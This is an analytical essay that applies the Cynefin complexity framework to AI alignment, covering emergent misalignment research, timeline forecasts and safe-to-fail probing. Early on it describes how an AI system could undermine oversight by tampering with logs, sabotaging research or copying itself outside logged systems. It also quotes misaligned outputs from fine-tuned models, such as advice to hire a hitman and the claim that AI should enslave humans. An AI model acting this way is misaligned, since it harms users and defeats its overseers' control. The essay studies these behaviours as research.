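Hendrycks and Woodside treat neural networks as complex for several reasons. A network spreads each function over many parts, which are linked by numerous weak, nonlinear connections. Developers choose the training goal, and the training process determines what the network learns. The network can also adapt to examples it is given in use. Much of this matches Snowden and Boone's list, and it explains why people usually can't predict from the weights how a model will behave in a new situation.

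Groups of AI agents add complexity because one agent's output becomes another's input, so testing every agent alone does not test the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, not counting larger combinations or the order in which things happen. Competing developers also react to one another, and each company's choice depends on its guess about the others. If one delays a release for safety reasons, its rivals may slow down too or hurry to take its customers. Public reaction is similar, except that campaigners, companies and politicians all change it by trying to predict it.

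*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk, adds that AI systems, unlike other engineered systems, can in principle act on every level of their own oversight. A developer oversees a model, company leaders oversee the developer, and regulators and courts oversee the company. An AI system could interfere with these levels by tampering with logs, sabotaging research or influencing politics, for instance. The essay takes its title and method from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system and doesn't look for a single root cause of an accident.

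The essay still uses analysis to examine what each overseer can observe, how well it understands what it observes, how it decides, and what it can do. An AI company observes its agents mostly through logs, so it could no longer observe an agent that copied itself outside the logged systems. Engineers can work on that weakness with ordinary methods, but repairing each part doesn't establish that the whole is safe. Kempermann found the same problem with the solved parts of Parkinson's disease.

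### Emergent misalignment

One unusually well-studied case shows what else a model can learn from its training. In February 2025, researchers reported that a language model trained to write bad computer code had started giving malicious answers about other things. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and what followed, and calls the effect emergent misalignment.

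The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. The answers didn't point out the weakness, and nothing in the examples mentioned violence, politics or AI. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as expected.

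The researchers then asked questions unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines, and when someone asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models. Another AI model scored the answers, and the questions were likely to draw out misaligned ones, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

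The control experiments made the result more puzzling. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That model apparently stayed well behaved too. A model trained to accept harmful requests accepted them, but it wasn't malicious unprompted in the same way. The researchers guessed that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

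Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues say that their findings surprised researchers in the field. The survey is much better evidence of unpredictability than the usual complaint that neural networks are black boxes, because it recorded what experts expected before they knew the results.

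Explanations followed within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, turned these up and down, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

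The researchers named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less malicious. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with those characters' other habits.

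Soligo and colleagues add a reason why training takes this route. They had to add a special penalty to the training to make a model learn only the narrow bad task. The broad solution fitted the examples better and was more stable when they disturbed it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the persona account to four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening single features in these models produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

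Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. They also found that the toxic persona feature may give early warning of misalignment, because it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still gave a score of zero.

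### Whether the problem became complicated

By the middle of 2025, researchers had found a cause of emergent misalignment, a way to detect it and an easy fix. If those findings had held up, emergent misalignment would have been a clear example of a pattern moving from the complex domain to the complicated one.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for the misalignment caused by training on bad examples. The first diluted the bad examples with good ones, the second added good training afterwards, and the third, known as inoculation prompting, attached an instruction that made the bad behaviour seem acceptable. The remedies largely worked on the standard questions, but the misalignment returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training data.

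In one of these experiments, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The effect was larger with code. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code passed the standard test, with a misalignment rate below 0.4%, but the rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked the same questions and told it to format its answers as Python code.

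The second remedy is essentially Wang and colleagues' cure. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples, far more than the original 120, but code-related cues still brought the bad behaviour back. They also revisited the control experiment in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and found that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples showed significant misalignment when the questions mentioned an educational purpose. So one of the controls that had supported the first explanation was less free of misalignment than it had appeared. The remedies do lower the rate of bad behaviour even when a cue is present, but a developer who relied on the standard test would have declared these models cured.

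Other results are unstable in more mundane ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of that effect came from a difference in answer length in the training data. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen training sets. It finds that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave quite differently, and that a model's size has no clear link to its susceptibility. Size isn't the same as ability, so this doesn't contradict the pattern that Betley and colleagues saw in OpenAI's models, but that pattern would have been a poor guide to which of the eight models were at risk.

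The best case for calling the problem complicated comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). Before any bad training, they measured how far a model's internal representation of a question was from the average for the training examples. The closer the question, the more malicious the answers became after training. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance put the questions in perfect order. Before the bad training it was about −0.07, so the pattern isn't just due to some questions always getting malicious answers.

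This prediction was made beforehand, so it counts for more than another explanation made afterwards. But Li and colleagues grouped the questions and averaged the scores within each group, so the method is better at ranking kinds of question than at predicting a single answer. They also reported the correlation from the layer of the network where it was strongest, although they found the same pattern in many other layers. Finally, someone has to suspect the training data before measuring the distance to it.

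Li and colleagues also disagree with the earlier explanations. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different bad datasets ended up with nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, but Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had a similar format. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and from insecure code were almost unrelated (a similarity of −0.04, where 1 means identical). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse. Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona, which is central to Wang and colleagues' account. Vetter and colleagues published support for the persona account in the same month.

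Under Snowden's 2019 test, a situation is probably complicated if the experts agree. By that test, the general problem hasn't yet moved from complex to complicated, but some narrower questions have. If a developer knows that a training set contains bad examples and knows which questions matter, specialists can now estimate where the damage will be worst and reduce it. Predicting which behaviors a model will learn from a large, mixed training set is still complex when nobody has thought to test for those behaviors. The manager in the factory example could forget about the worn part once someone had replaced it. Developers can't forget about misalignment in the same way, because the remedies tested so far partly change where it appears.

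Kurtz and Snowden's idea of retrospective coherence fits the episode well. The persona explanation makes the original result look almost inevitable, yet nobody had used it to predict the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they were looking for a behaviour somebody had already found, which was easy to reproduce and recognise, and that finding unknown problems would be harder.

### Whether anyone can solve alignment

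One surprising side effect has taken this much work, so it is reasonable to ask whether alignment is the sort of problem that has a solution. In *“AI Alignment” isn't a problem — it's a myth*, Charley Johnson, who writes the newsletter Untangled, uses Cynefin to argue that it isn't.

Johnson co-founded a centre for digital development at USAID, the American aid agency. Every programme there had a "logical framework", which set out how inputs would lead to outputs and how outputs would achieve the purpose. He came to think that planning this way assumed an ordered world, whereas most of the places where the agency worked were unordered. He sees the same mistake in alignment research. In his view, AI systems have to act in a mostly complex world, but people who speak of "solving" alignment assume that experts could find the right answer by analysis. He would replace this approach with continuing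 experiments and a wide range of perspectives.

This works well against one version of the alignment problem, in which an AI system's effects on society should match what people want. No analysis could fully solve that version, because people disagree about what they want and the system changes their wants as they use it. Johnson, following the writer Brian Christian, adds that the labels in training data already contain somebody's values.

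But researchers usually mean only that the system should pursue what its developers or users intend. That doesn't require a predictable world. A doctor can reliably act in a patient's interest while treating a body that nobody fully understands, and will make mistakes without being disloyal. To show that this narrower problem has no solution, Johnson would need to show that the process that forms a system's goals is complex and will stay so. He doesn't discuss that process, although emergent misalignment would have supported his argument.

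He also goes further than Cynefin when he writes that cause and effect "just doesn't apply" in unordered systems. In Cynefin, causes exist in the complex domain too, and people can move a stable pattern from that domain into the complicated one. So even if alignment is complex today, Cynefin implies that nobody will reach the solution by analysis alone, not that the solution is a myth.

Hendrycks and Woodside make a more careful argument, since they start from how neural networks behave. They apply several maxims from the study of systems to AI. People usually can't predict how a complex system will fail by looking at its structure, and they discover its most important variables by accident. A scaled-up system doesn't behave like the smaller one. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that researchers won't find a flawless solution by thinking very hard, and should work on many contributing factors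 at once. Hendrycks has since called AI safety a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem that nobody can settle once and for all.

Emergent misalignment is rather striking support for the first two maxims. By Li and colleagues' account, its discoverers found it by accident, and the expert survey shows that it hadn't been apparent from the model's structure. But most of the maxims come from *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book of aphorisms, and aphorisms are easy to match to events that have already happened. Hendrycks and Woodside call complex systems theory predictive because it anticipated some later ideas in AI safety, but a harder test would be to use it to predict the next surprise.

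A problem in a complex system can still have a final solution. Smallpox spread through human societies, which are as complex as anything on Snowden and Boone's list, and people eradicated it without having to predict each outbreak. They needed a vaccine that worked nearly everywhere and a way of finding cases quickly. It helped a great deal that the virus changed little from one decade to the next. AI developers keep building new systems, so a safety method that worked on the last one may not work on the next. For as long as they do, Hendrycks and Woodside are probably right that the work won't end, but because the systems keep changing rather than because they are complex.

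Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, thinks the solution to alignment may be quite simple. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work reliably. He says people with that book could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, but nobody has those ideas yet.

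His model for such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a function, and for decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it by the slope of this curve at every layer. The slope of the standard sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers, leaving the weights aside, the signal shrinks by a factor of at least a million (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). The function that replaced it, ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For positive inputs, its slope is exactly 1, so the signal passes through undiminished. ReLU is very simple to compute, but the field took decades to adopt it widely.

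In Cynefin's terms, Yudkowsky is describing an ordered problem whose answer nobody will find soon enough. Whether he is right that it is ordered depends on the textbook, which is only a thought experiment. It is easy to see in hindsight that ReLU was simple and had been available all along, but harder to recall the many simple ideas that failed. The example shows that a problem that looks hard can have an easy answer, but it doesn't show that alignment has one.

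In Yudkowsky's story, the people who wrote the textbook had a century and as many attempts as they liked. They could probe until stable patterns appeared and then write them down, which is how Cynefin says knowledge moves from the complex domain to the complicated one. So the existence of such a book wouldn't prove that the problem had been ordered from the start. A better test would be whether its methods still worked on systems that its writers had never seen.

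The classification may make little difference to people who have to decide now. Snowden's 2007 advice is to move a problem to the complex domain if finding the answer would take too long, and then to experiment. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but he argues that they could not survive a failed trial of a sufficiently powerful one. If he is right, analysis is too slow and experimenting on such a system is too dangerous, and Cynefin has no sequence of steps for that situation.

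Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explains why the textbook is still so far away. Early AI researchers wanted a theory of how minds work and didn't get one. Their successors mostly train very large networks on very large amounts of data, which produces capable systems that they don't understand well. Soares expects that if people could read the inner workings of these systems, they would find a tangle of coincidences and makeshift solutions. He also expects that whoever untangles them will learn how to make AI more capable before learning how to make it safe.

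Soares's complaint is about prediction, not messiness, which chemists might say is compatible with science. He suggests that if the field succeeded, researchers could write small programs by hand that do what parts of a trained network do, and would identify strange failures before anyone had observed them. Several teams that had shown these abilities would also have competing theories of what happens when a system grows.

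This is more useful than the myth or the textbook because people can use it to check whether alignment is moving towards the complicated domain. The field failed this check in the expert survey, which was done before emergent misalignment became known. The work by Li and colleagues passes a small part of it, for one kind of failure that others had already discovered.

### Regular trends and large revisions

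The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress is predictable enough to count as ordered. Some measures of AI ability rise so regularly that they seem to belong in the ordered domains. The best known is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra used this trend to forecast the horizon at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. By early March, a new model was at about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much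 too conservative. However, the 12-hour estimate was imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Errors in an estimated growth rate compound over time, so a trend that seemed to mislead Cotra within two months would be much less useful for forecasting five years ahead.

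Forecasts of what the abilities will lead to have been far less steady. The research group AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better models and more evidence.

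A much larger revision came less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, all their forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

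The feedback is the part that looks complex. When AI helps to build better AI, the rate of progress depends on progress so far, and a small error in estimating the strength of that effect can move the forecast date by years. Competition makes forecasting harder, because companies decide how much to spend and what to release partly in response to such forecasts.

But a forecaster's surprise doesn't prove that a system is complex. A poor model of an ordered process would also surprise forecasters, and Lifland and colleagues are still examining whether theirs had the wrong parameters or the wrong structure. Events with a probability below 4% also sometimes happen. The November evidence is an estimate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

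Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them on reflection. One of his objections is that more computing power for experiments may explain a good part of the speed-up. Another concerns the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Progress in automating AI research supports that forecast only if an excellent AI researcher can soon become excellent at everything else. People who expect slower progress often doubt this, because other fields may need data that AI systems can't get by doing AI research. METR's assessment has no evidence on whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

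## How a safe-to-fail experiment works

In Cynefin, safe-to-fail experiments are the recommended approach when nobody can predict how rival AI companies or the public will react. Snowden also calls them safe-fail probes. Ecologists were using the term "safe-fail" in the 1970s, before Cynefin existed, when thinking about forests, dams and nuclear power.

### Fail-safe and safe-fail

Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975), in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, distinguish two ways of dealing with failure. They credit the terms to W. C. Clark, who coined them at an energy research meeting in 1974. People who follow a fail-safe policy try to make sure that nothing goes wrong by reducing the probability of failure. Under a safe-fail policy, they accept that something will eventually go wrong and try to limit the harm. A town that builds a dam against floods is following a fail-safe policy. If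 it puts its houses on high ground and keeps the low ground as playing fields, its policy is safe-fail, because the river can flood without doing much damage.

Jones and colleagues trace the safe-fail strategy to Holling's idea of resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). In the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling explained that ecologists had used "resilience" in two senses. One emphasises efficiency, constancy and predictability, which engineers want in fail-safe design, while the other emphasises a system's ability to persist while changing unpredictably.

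Holling and his co-authors suspected that some systems need occasional small disasters. The spruce budworm, an insect, periodically devastates the balsam fir in Canadian forests, which lets other trees grow and keeps the forest diverse. Managers in New Brunswick had controlled the insect fairly successfully for more than 25 years, but they knew that if control ever failed, the outbreak would be much worse than the one they had set out to prevent.

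Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a system that collapses when the pressure on it passes a threshold. The threshold is 2*h*³ and the system falls by 3*h* when it collapses, where *h* depends on how the managers have set it up. With *h* = 1, the system can take a pressure of 2 and falls by 3 when it collapses. With *h* = 2, it can take a pressure of 16 but falls by 6, so collapses are much rarer but twice as large.

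The expected loss is the probability of collapse times the damage it does. Since the threshold rises much faster than the size of the fall, the sturdier system is usually better by that measure, unless the damage climbs extremely steeply with the size of the fall. Jones and colleagues admit this, but don't think minimising the expected loss is the right aim. They also chose the equation because it is mathematically simple and didn't fit it to any real forest. The equation therefore shows how postponing a disaster could make it worse, but not that postponing generally does.

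Nor did they want safe-fail design everywhere. Nobody, they pointed out, could now propose a trial nuclear plant and expect its failure to supply the missing knowledge. They suggested fail-safe design for the parts of a system that people know well and can monitor, and small, survivable disasters for the rest. Cynefin divides ordered from complex problems in much the same way. (Snowden's 2007 post calls "safe-fail design" probably mandatory in ordered systems, but he must have meant fail-safe.)

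Jones and colleagues call a forest or a society safe-fail if it can recover from a failure, whereas Snowden applies the term to an experiment whose failure does little harm. A large experiment in a robust system could do less harm than a tiny one in a fragile system, so anyone planning a probe has to know something about both the experiment and the system.

### Snowden's procedure for probes

By the time a group starts designing probes, it has already taken the ordered parts out of its problem. People usually disagree about what is left, because the evidence is contradictory, and the longer they argue, the more attached they become to their positions. In his 2007 post for The Cynefin Co, Snowden has the group start experimenting before that happens:

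1. **Design.** Everyone with an idea that has even a remote chance of being true or useful designs a small experiment based on it. The experiment doesn't have to prove the idea. It only has to be consistent with it.
2. **Cost and challenge.** The group works out the details and the cost of each experiment, and other people challenge it. They reject nothing unless resources run short, which is rare, because the experiments are small and give quick feedback.
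3. **Check that the outcome is observable.** People must be able to notice good and bad patterns, though they don't necessarily have to measure them.
4. **Start.** The group looks for elements that several experiments share, provides the resources, and sets up monitoring and review.

Afterwards, people amplify the good patterns and dampen the bad ones. Suppose patients at a clinic keep missing appointments and the staff disagree about why. They can try different remedies without settling the disagreement first. One doctor thinks patients forget, so she texts hers the day before. Another thinks they can't leave work, so he opens one evening a week. If the evening fills up, the clinic adds a second. If the messages annoy people, the first doctor stops sending them.

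The pattern worth amplifying may be one nobody was looking for. Snowden and Boone give the example of YouTube, whose founders couldn't have predicted everything people would do with online video. When users began to express political views there, the company built on this by sponsoring a debate between presidential candidates.

Rejecting almost nothing helps the group include unpopular ideas, but it means the group relies heavily on the second step to catch dangerous experiments. An experiment can be cheap to run and still do serious harm if it goes wrong. For example, the clinic could try a new drug dose for the price of a few tablets. Snowden wouldn't count this as safe-to-fail, but someone has to notice the danger while the group is discussing costs, and the person who proposed the experiment may not be the best judge.

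Snowden spends much of the post commenting on nine rules from a colleague, Raymond. He mostly agrees with Raymond that people should try several experiments on the same system, even at the same time. This is faster than trying them one after another, and it keeps the group from settling on one explanation too early, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If the same patients get text messages and evening appointments in the same week, and attendance improves, nobody will know which change to keep. The clinic can avoid this by trying the two ideas on different patients. Snowden also allows different people, or people in different places, to run the same experiment, which helps show whether a result depends on local circumstances.

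Raymond wants people to decide beforehand what will count as success or failure, but Snowden would delete that rule. He wants people to monitor experiments rather than measure them, and he considers the words "success" and "failure" inappropriate for probes. This makes sense if the most valuable result could be a surprise, as it was at YouTube. But people who decide afterwards what counts as a good pattern can find one in almost anything, especially if the experiment was their own idea. A group could get most of the benefit of both approaches by writing down beforehand which results would make it stop the experiment, while leaving open what would make it continue.

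Snowden also rejects the advice never to make the same mistake twice. An experiment that failed last year might work now because the context has changed, and people have killed many good initiatives by saying "we have tried that." He accepts that an experiment that worked last year might likewise fail now, and he warns people who copy others' experiments that their own context is different. But a group can learn less from any single probe if it gives more weight to context.

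### A dangerous problem and a harmless experiment

Snowden answers "yes and no" to Raymond's advice to start in a low-risk area. Complex problems are usually urgent, and leaving them unsolved can do serious harm. He thinks the problem area can be very risky as long as the experiment isn't, and in his experience complexity-based strategies work much better in such areas. He gives no cases to support that last claim, but the distinction between a risky area and a risky experiment doesn't depend on it. The forum for frightened residents in Palatine is a good example of the distinction. The town could have lost its confidence for years, but a forum that nobody attended would have wasted only an evening of police time.

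The Apollo 13 engineers went further and kept the experiment physically away from the danger. They were trying to make the square air filters from one part of the spacecraft fit the round sockets in another, and they worked on a copy on the ground that matched the spacecraft in the ways that mattered. For example, a hose too short to reach a filter on the table would also be too short in space. If the filters had behaved differently in weightlessness, a solution that worked perfectly in Houston could have failed on board. The attempts on the ground made success much more likely, but the last step still wasn't safe to fail, because the astronauts had to build the device and breathe through it. Anyone who tests a dangerous system on a copy, as AI developers often do, has to ask how well the copy matches the real system.

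### When a probe is worth its cost

Engineers had a theory of probing well before Snowden. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the idea of a controller that has to steer a system and learn about it at the same time. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes combining trial actions, taken to learn about the system, with actions that bring it to the required state. A single action can do both. A driver who brakes gently on an icy road slows the car and finds out how slippery the road is.

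The best action minimises the expected cost now plus the expected cost later, where the later cost depends on what the action reveals:

*J*(*I*) = min over *u* of E[*c*(*x*, *u*) + *J*(*I*′)]

Here *I* is what the controller knows, *u* is the action, *x* is the state of the system, *c* is the immediate loss, and *I*′ is what the controller will know after seeing the result. E is the average over all possible outcomes. An action that raises *c* can still be best if it improves *I*′ enough.

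A small example shows the trade-off. A room is 3 degrees too cold and has a dial with no markings. Each notch changes the temperature by one degree, but nobody knows which direction warms the room, and both are equally likely. The people in the room can turn the dial once an hour for two hours. After each turn, they incur a penalty equal to the square of the temperature error in degrees.

If they leave the dial alone, the penalty is 9 each hour, or 18 in total. If they turn it one notch in the first hour, the room ends up either 2 or 4 degrees too cold, for a penalty of 4 or 16, which averages 10. They then know how the dial works, so they can set the temperature exactly right in the second hour and have no penalty. On average, the probe raises the first hour's penalty by 1 and lowers the second hour's by 9.

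Now suppose their thermometer can't detect a change smaller than *d* degrees. To learn anything, they have to turn the dial at least *d* notches, and the average penalty for the first hour is then 9 + *d*².

| Smallest change they can notice | Average cost with a probe | Cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 10 | 18 |
| 2 degrees | 13 | 18 |
| 3 degrees | 18 | 18 |
| 4 degrees | 25 | 18 |

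The probe is worth making as long as *d* is below 3. This helps justify Snowden's rule that outcomes must be observable, because a group that can't see small effects has to run large experiments. Whether the probe is worth making also depends on how long people will use what they learn. Over ten hours, the same probe would save 9 in each of the nine later hours, and it would be worth making for any *d* below 9.

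At *d* = 4, the room could end up 7 degrees too cold. The calculation averages this outcome with the better one, which is reasonable only if the people in the room can survive the cold.

The two directions are equally likely, so the dial's estimated effect is zero. Someone who acted only on that estimate would see no point in turning the dial and would never learn what it does. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated almost this situation. They divided the expected cost into a deterministic part, a caution part for the uncertainty that the action can't reduce, and a probing part for the uncertainty that it can. They compared several controllers over 10,000 runs in each of seven cases. In the case where the estimated effect of acting was zero, four controllers did nothing and had an average cost of 24.10. The controller that allowed for the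 value of probing averaged 18.70, and the best possible first action would have reduced the cost to 17.60.

But in the other six cases, the probing controller did slightly worse than one that allowed for uncertainty without planning to learn. Caution mattered more than probing in all six. A large action through a poorly understood control is risky, which favors smaller actions over more informative ones. The simulations also lasted only two steps, so there was little time to use what a probe revealed. Deliberate probes were worth most when people would otherwise have done nothing. Bar-Shalom and Tse add that the other controllers had to act anyway and learned by accident from seeing what happened.

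Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* that a probe reveals nothing extra if it can move a system but can't change how accurately people will know its state. In that case, they may as well treat their best estimate as the truth. In his example, the state has variance 2 before a measurement and the measurement error has variance *R*, so the measurement yields ½ ln(1 + 2/*R*) units of information. If *R* is the same everywhere, every action is equally informative. But if the instrument gets worse away from zero, so that *R* = 1 + *x*², staying at zero yields about 0.55 units and moving to *x* = 2 yields about 0.17. People make the same kind of choice when they walk closer to a sign to read it.

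The full calculation is usually too hard, so engineers look for special cases and approximations. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit best policy against worst-case disturbances for one simple class of systems. The controller adds random variation to its actions until it has enough data. Snowden doesn't give a rule for when to stop probing.

Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, come closest to an engineering version of a safe-to-fail probe. They wanted a drone to learn about its air resistance and a racing car to learn about its tyre grip without crashing. Each time the software plans ahead, it generates informative manoeuvres and pairs each with a backup plan. It discards any pair that fails a safety check, then any that would use too much of a fixed exploration budget. It picks the most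 informative manoeuvre left, or if there are none, the vehicle continues with its existing safe plan. In the second step of Snowden's procedure, a group does the same work by discussion.

But Naveed and colleagues can check safety only because they know the form of the equations and the limits within which the unknown numbers must lie. The people in the cold room also knew that the dial worked in one of two ways. Those are known unknowns, which Snowden and Boone put in the complicated domain. In a complex situation, people may not have a list of the possibilities, let alone probabilities for them. They can still use the mathematics to work out what to ask about a probe, such as what they would give up to run it, what they could observe, and how long they could use the answer. But they can't get the numbers from the mathematics, and a group that invents them may trust the result too much.

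### How well it has worked in ecology

Ecologists have been trying to learn from deliberate interventions for about half a century, an approach they call "adaptive management". *Adaptive Management a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) traces this work to Holling's 1973 paper on resilience. The field also took up the "dual control problem" early on, in which managers have to choose between actions that should improve an ecosystem and actions that should improve their knowledge of it. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) describes adaptive management as a response to this problem. Managers set goals, choose several options, plan how to interpret the results, intervene, monitor, and adjust.

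Westgate and colleagues found that only 61 of 1,336 articles about adaptive management claimed to describe someone doing it. Those 61 articles covered 54 projects, of which 27 had quantitative results, and only 13 compared those results with a model of how the system worked. They report that four of the projects lasted more than ten years, but the durations they list show only three.

The method didn't necessarily fail in the other cases. Most of the articles were never meant to report a project, and another 58 described projects that were still starting up. Managers may also have published results in technical reports that the search missed, but 13 is still a small number after more than thirty years of enthusiasm for the method.

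Some of the 13 were good. American waterfowl managers spent 25 years comparing several models of how the birds respond to management, and answered questions that Westgate and colleagues think they couldn't have answered in any other way. In New Zealand, conservationists trying to reintroduce a bird called the hihi learned useful things from a failed first attempt. On the Colorado River, by contrast, the main experiment is to release water from a single dam, so scientists can't run different releases side by side. They have to compare rival models' predictions with what the river did. Snowden's parallel probes have the same limitation wherever there is only one system to experiment on.

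Westgate and colleagues describe mostly ordinary obstacles to adaptive management. Effects in nature can take years to appear, and in that time funders could cut the budget, a government could change its policy, a fire could destroy the experimental plots, or the only person committed to the project could leave. Some agencies don't like to admit that they don't know what works. Others can't legally try the strongly contrasting treatments from which they would learn most. Many managers believe they are already practising adaptive management when they are only reacting to events.

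A later review, *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023), counted the obstacles mentioned in 65 papers on wildlife and found similar problems. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the management process, such as unclear goals, lack of money or poor communication. Another 14% concerned laws and institutions, and only 13% the ecosystem. But 11 of the review's 16 categories were about the process, so they would have collected 69% of the mentions if every category had come up equally often. The percentages also measure how often papers mention an obstacle, not how much damage it did. They therefore don't show that the organisations are a bigger problem than nature's complexity.

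There is less evidence on whether adaptive management leads to better results. The Conservation Measures Partnership (2021) looked for evidence and found little robust support for the common belief that it does. Westgate and colleagues still recommend adaptive management because they know of no clearly better approach, which is a weaker claim than saying it works.

It is debatable how far this record counts against Snowden's probes. They are smaller and quicker than most conservation projects and don't need years of funding, so they should escape some of these obstacles. But they lack the explicit models and planned comparisons that Westgate and colleagues consider the main advantage of adaptive management over trial and error. A probe that only has to be consistent with an idea is a weak test of that idea. *Accelerating learning and impact in conservation* (2025), which draws on conservation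 case studies, suggests combining the two approaches, with quick learning while a strategy is new and more rigorous evaluation as it matures.

Speed matters in the later stages too. Månsson and colleagues warn that learning step by step may be too slow when an ecosystem is changing quickly. This can happen even with good monitoring, as it has with geese in Europe. Countries that share the pink-footed goose agreed on a plan with population models, regular counts and common hunting quotas, and the population is now close to its target. The barnacle goose, however, went from threatened to superabundant in three or four decades. Although the change is obvious, the law still protects the species as if it were rare, so managers can't set a goal of reducing its numbers, even though hunters may shoot much less common geese.

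## When a failed experiment can be survived

Snowden wants probes to be safe to fail, but he leaves it to the group to decide which ones are. The group can check a proposed probe by imagining that it has failed and following the failure through. The probe does some harm, so the harm needs a limit. People have to notice it while they can still do something about it, and then repair enough of it to carry on. A failure is worth accepting only for what it teaches, so it also has to teach them about the situation they care about. That makes five conditions:

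1. The loss is bounded.
2. The outcome is observable.
3. There is time to respond.
4. People can undo the damage.
5. The result is informative about the case that matters.

The list is this text's own synthesis, not Snowden's, although he does ask for small experiments with observable outcomes.

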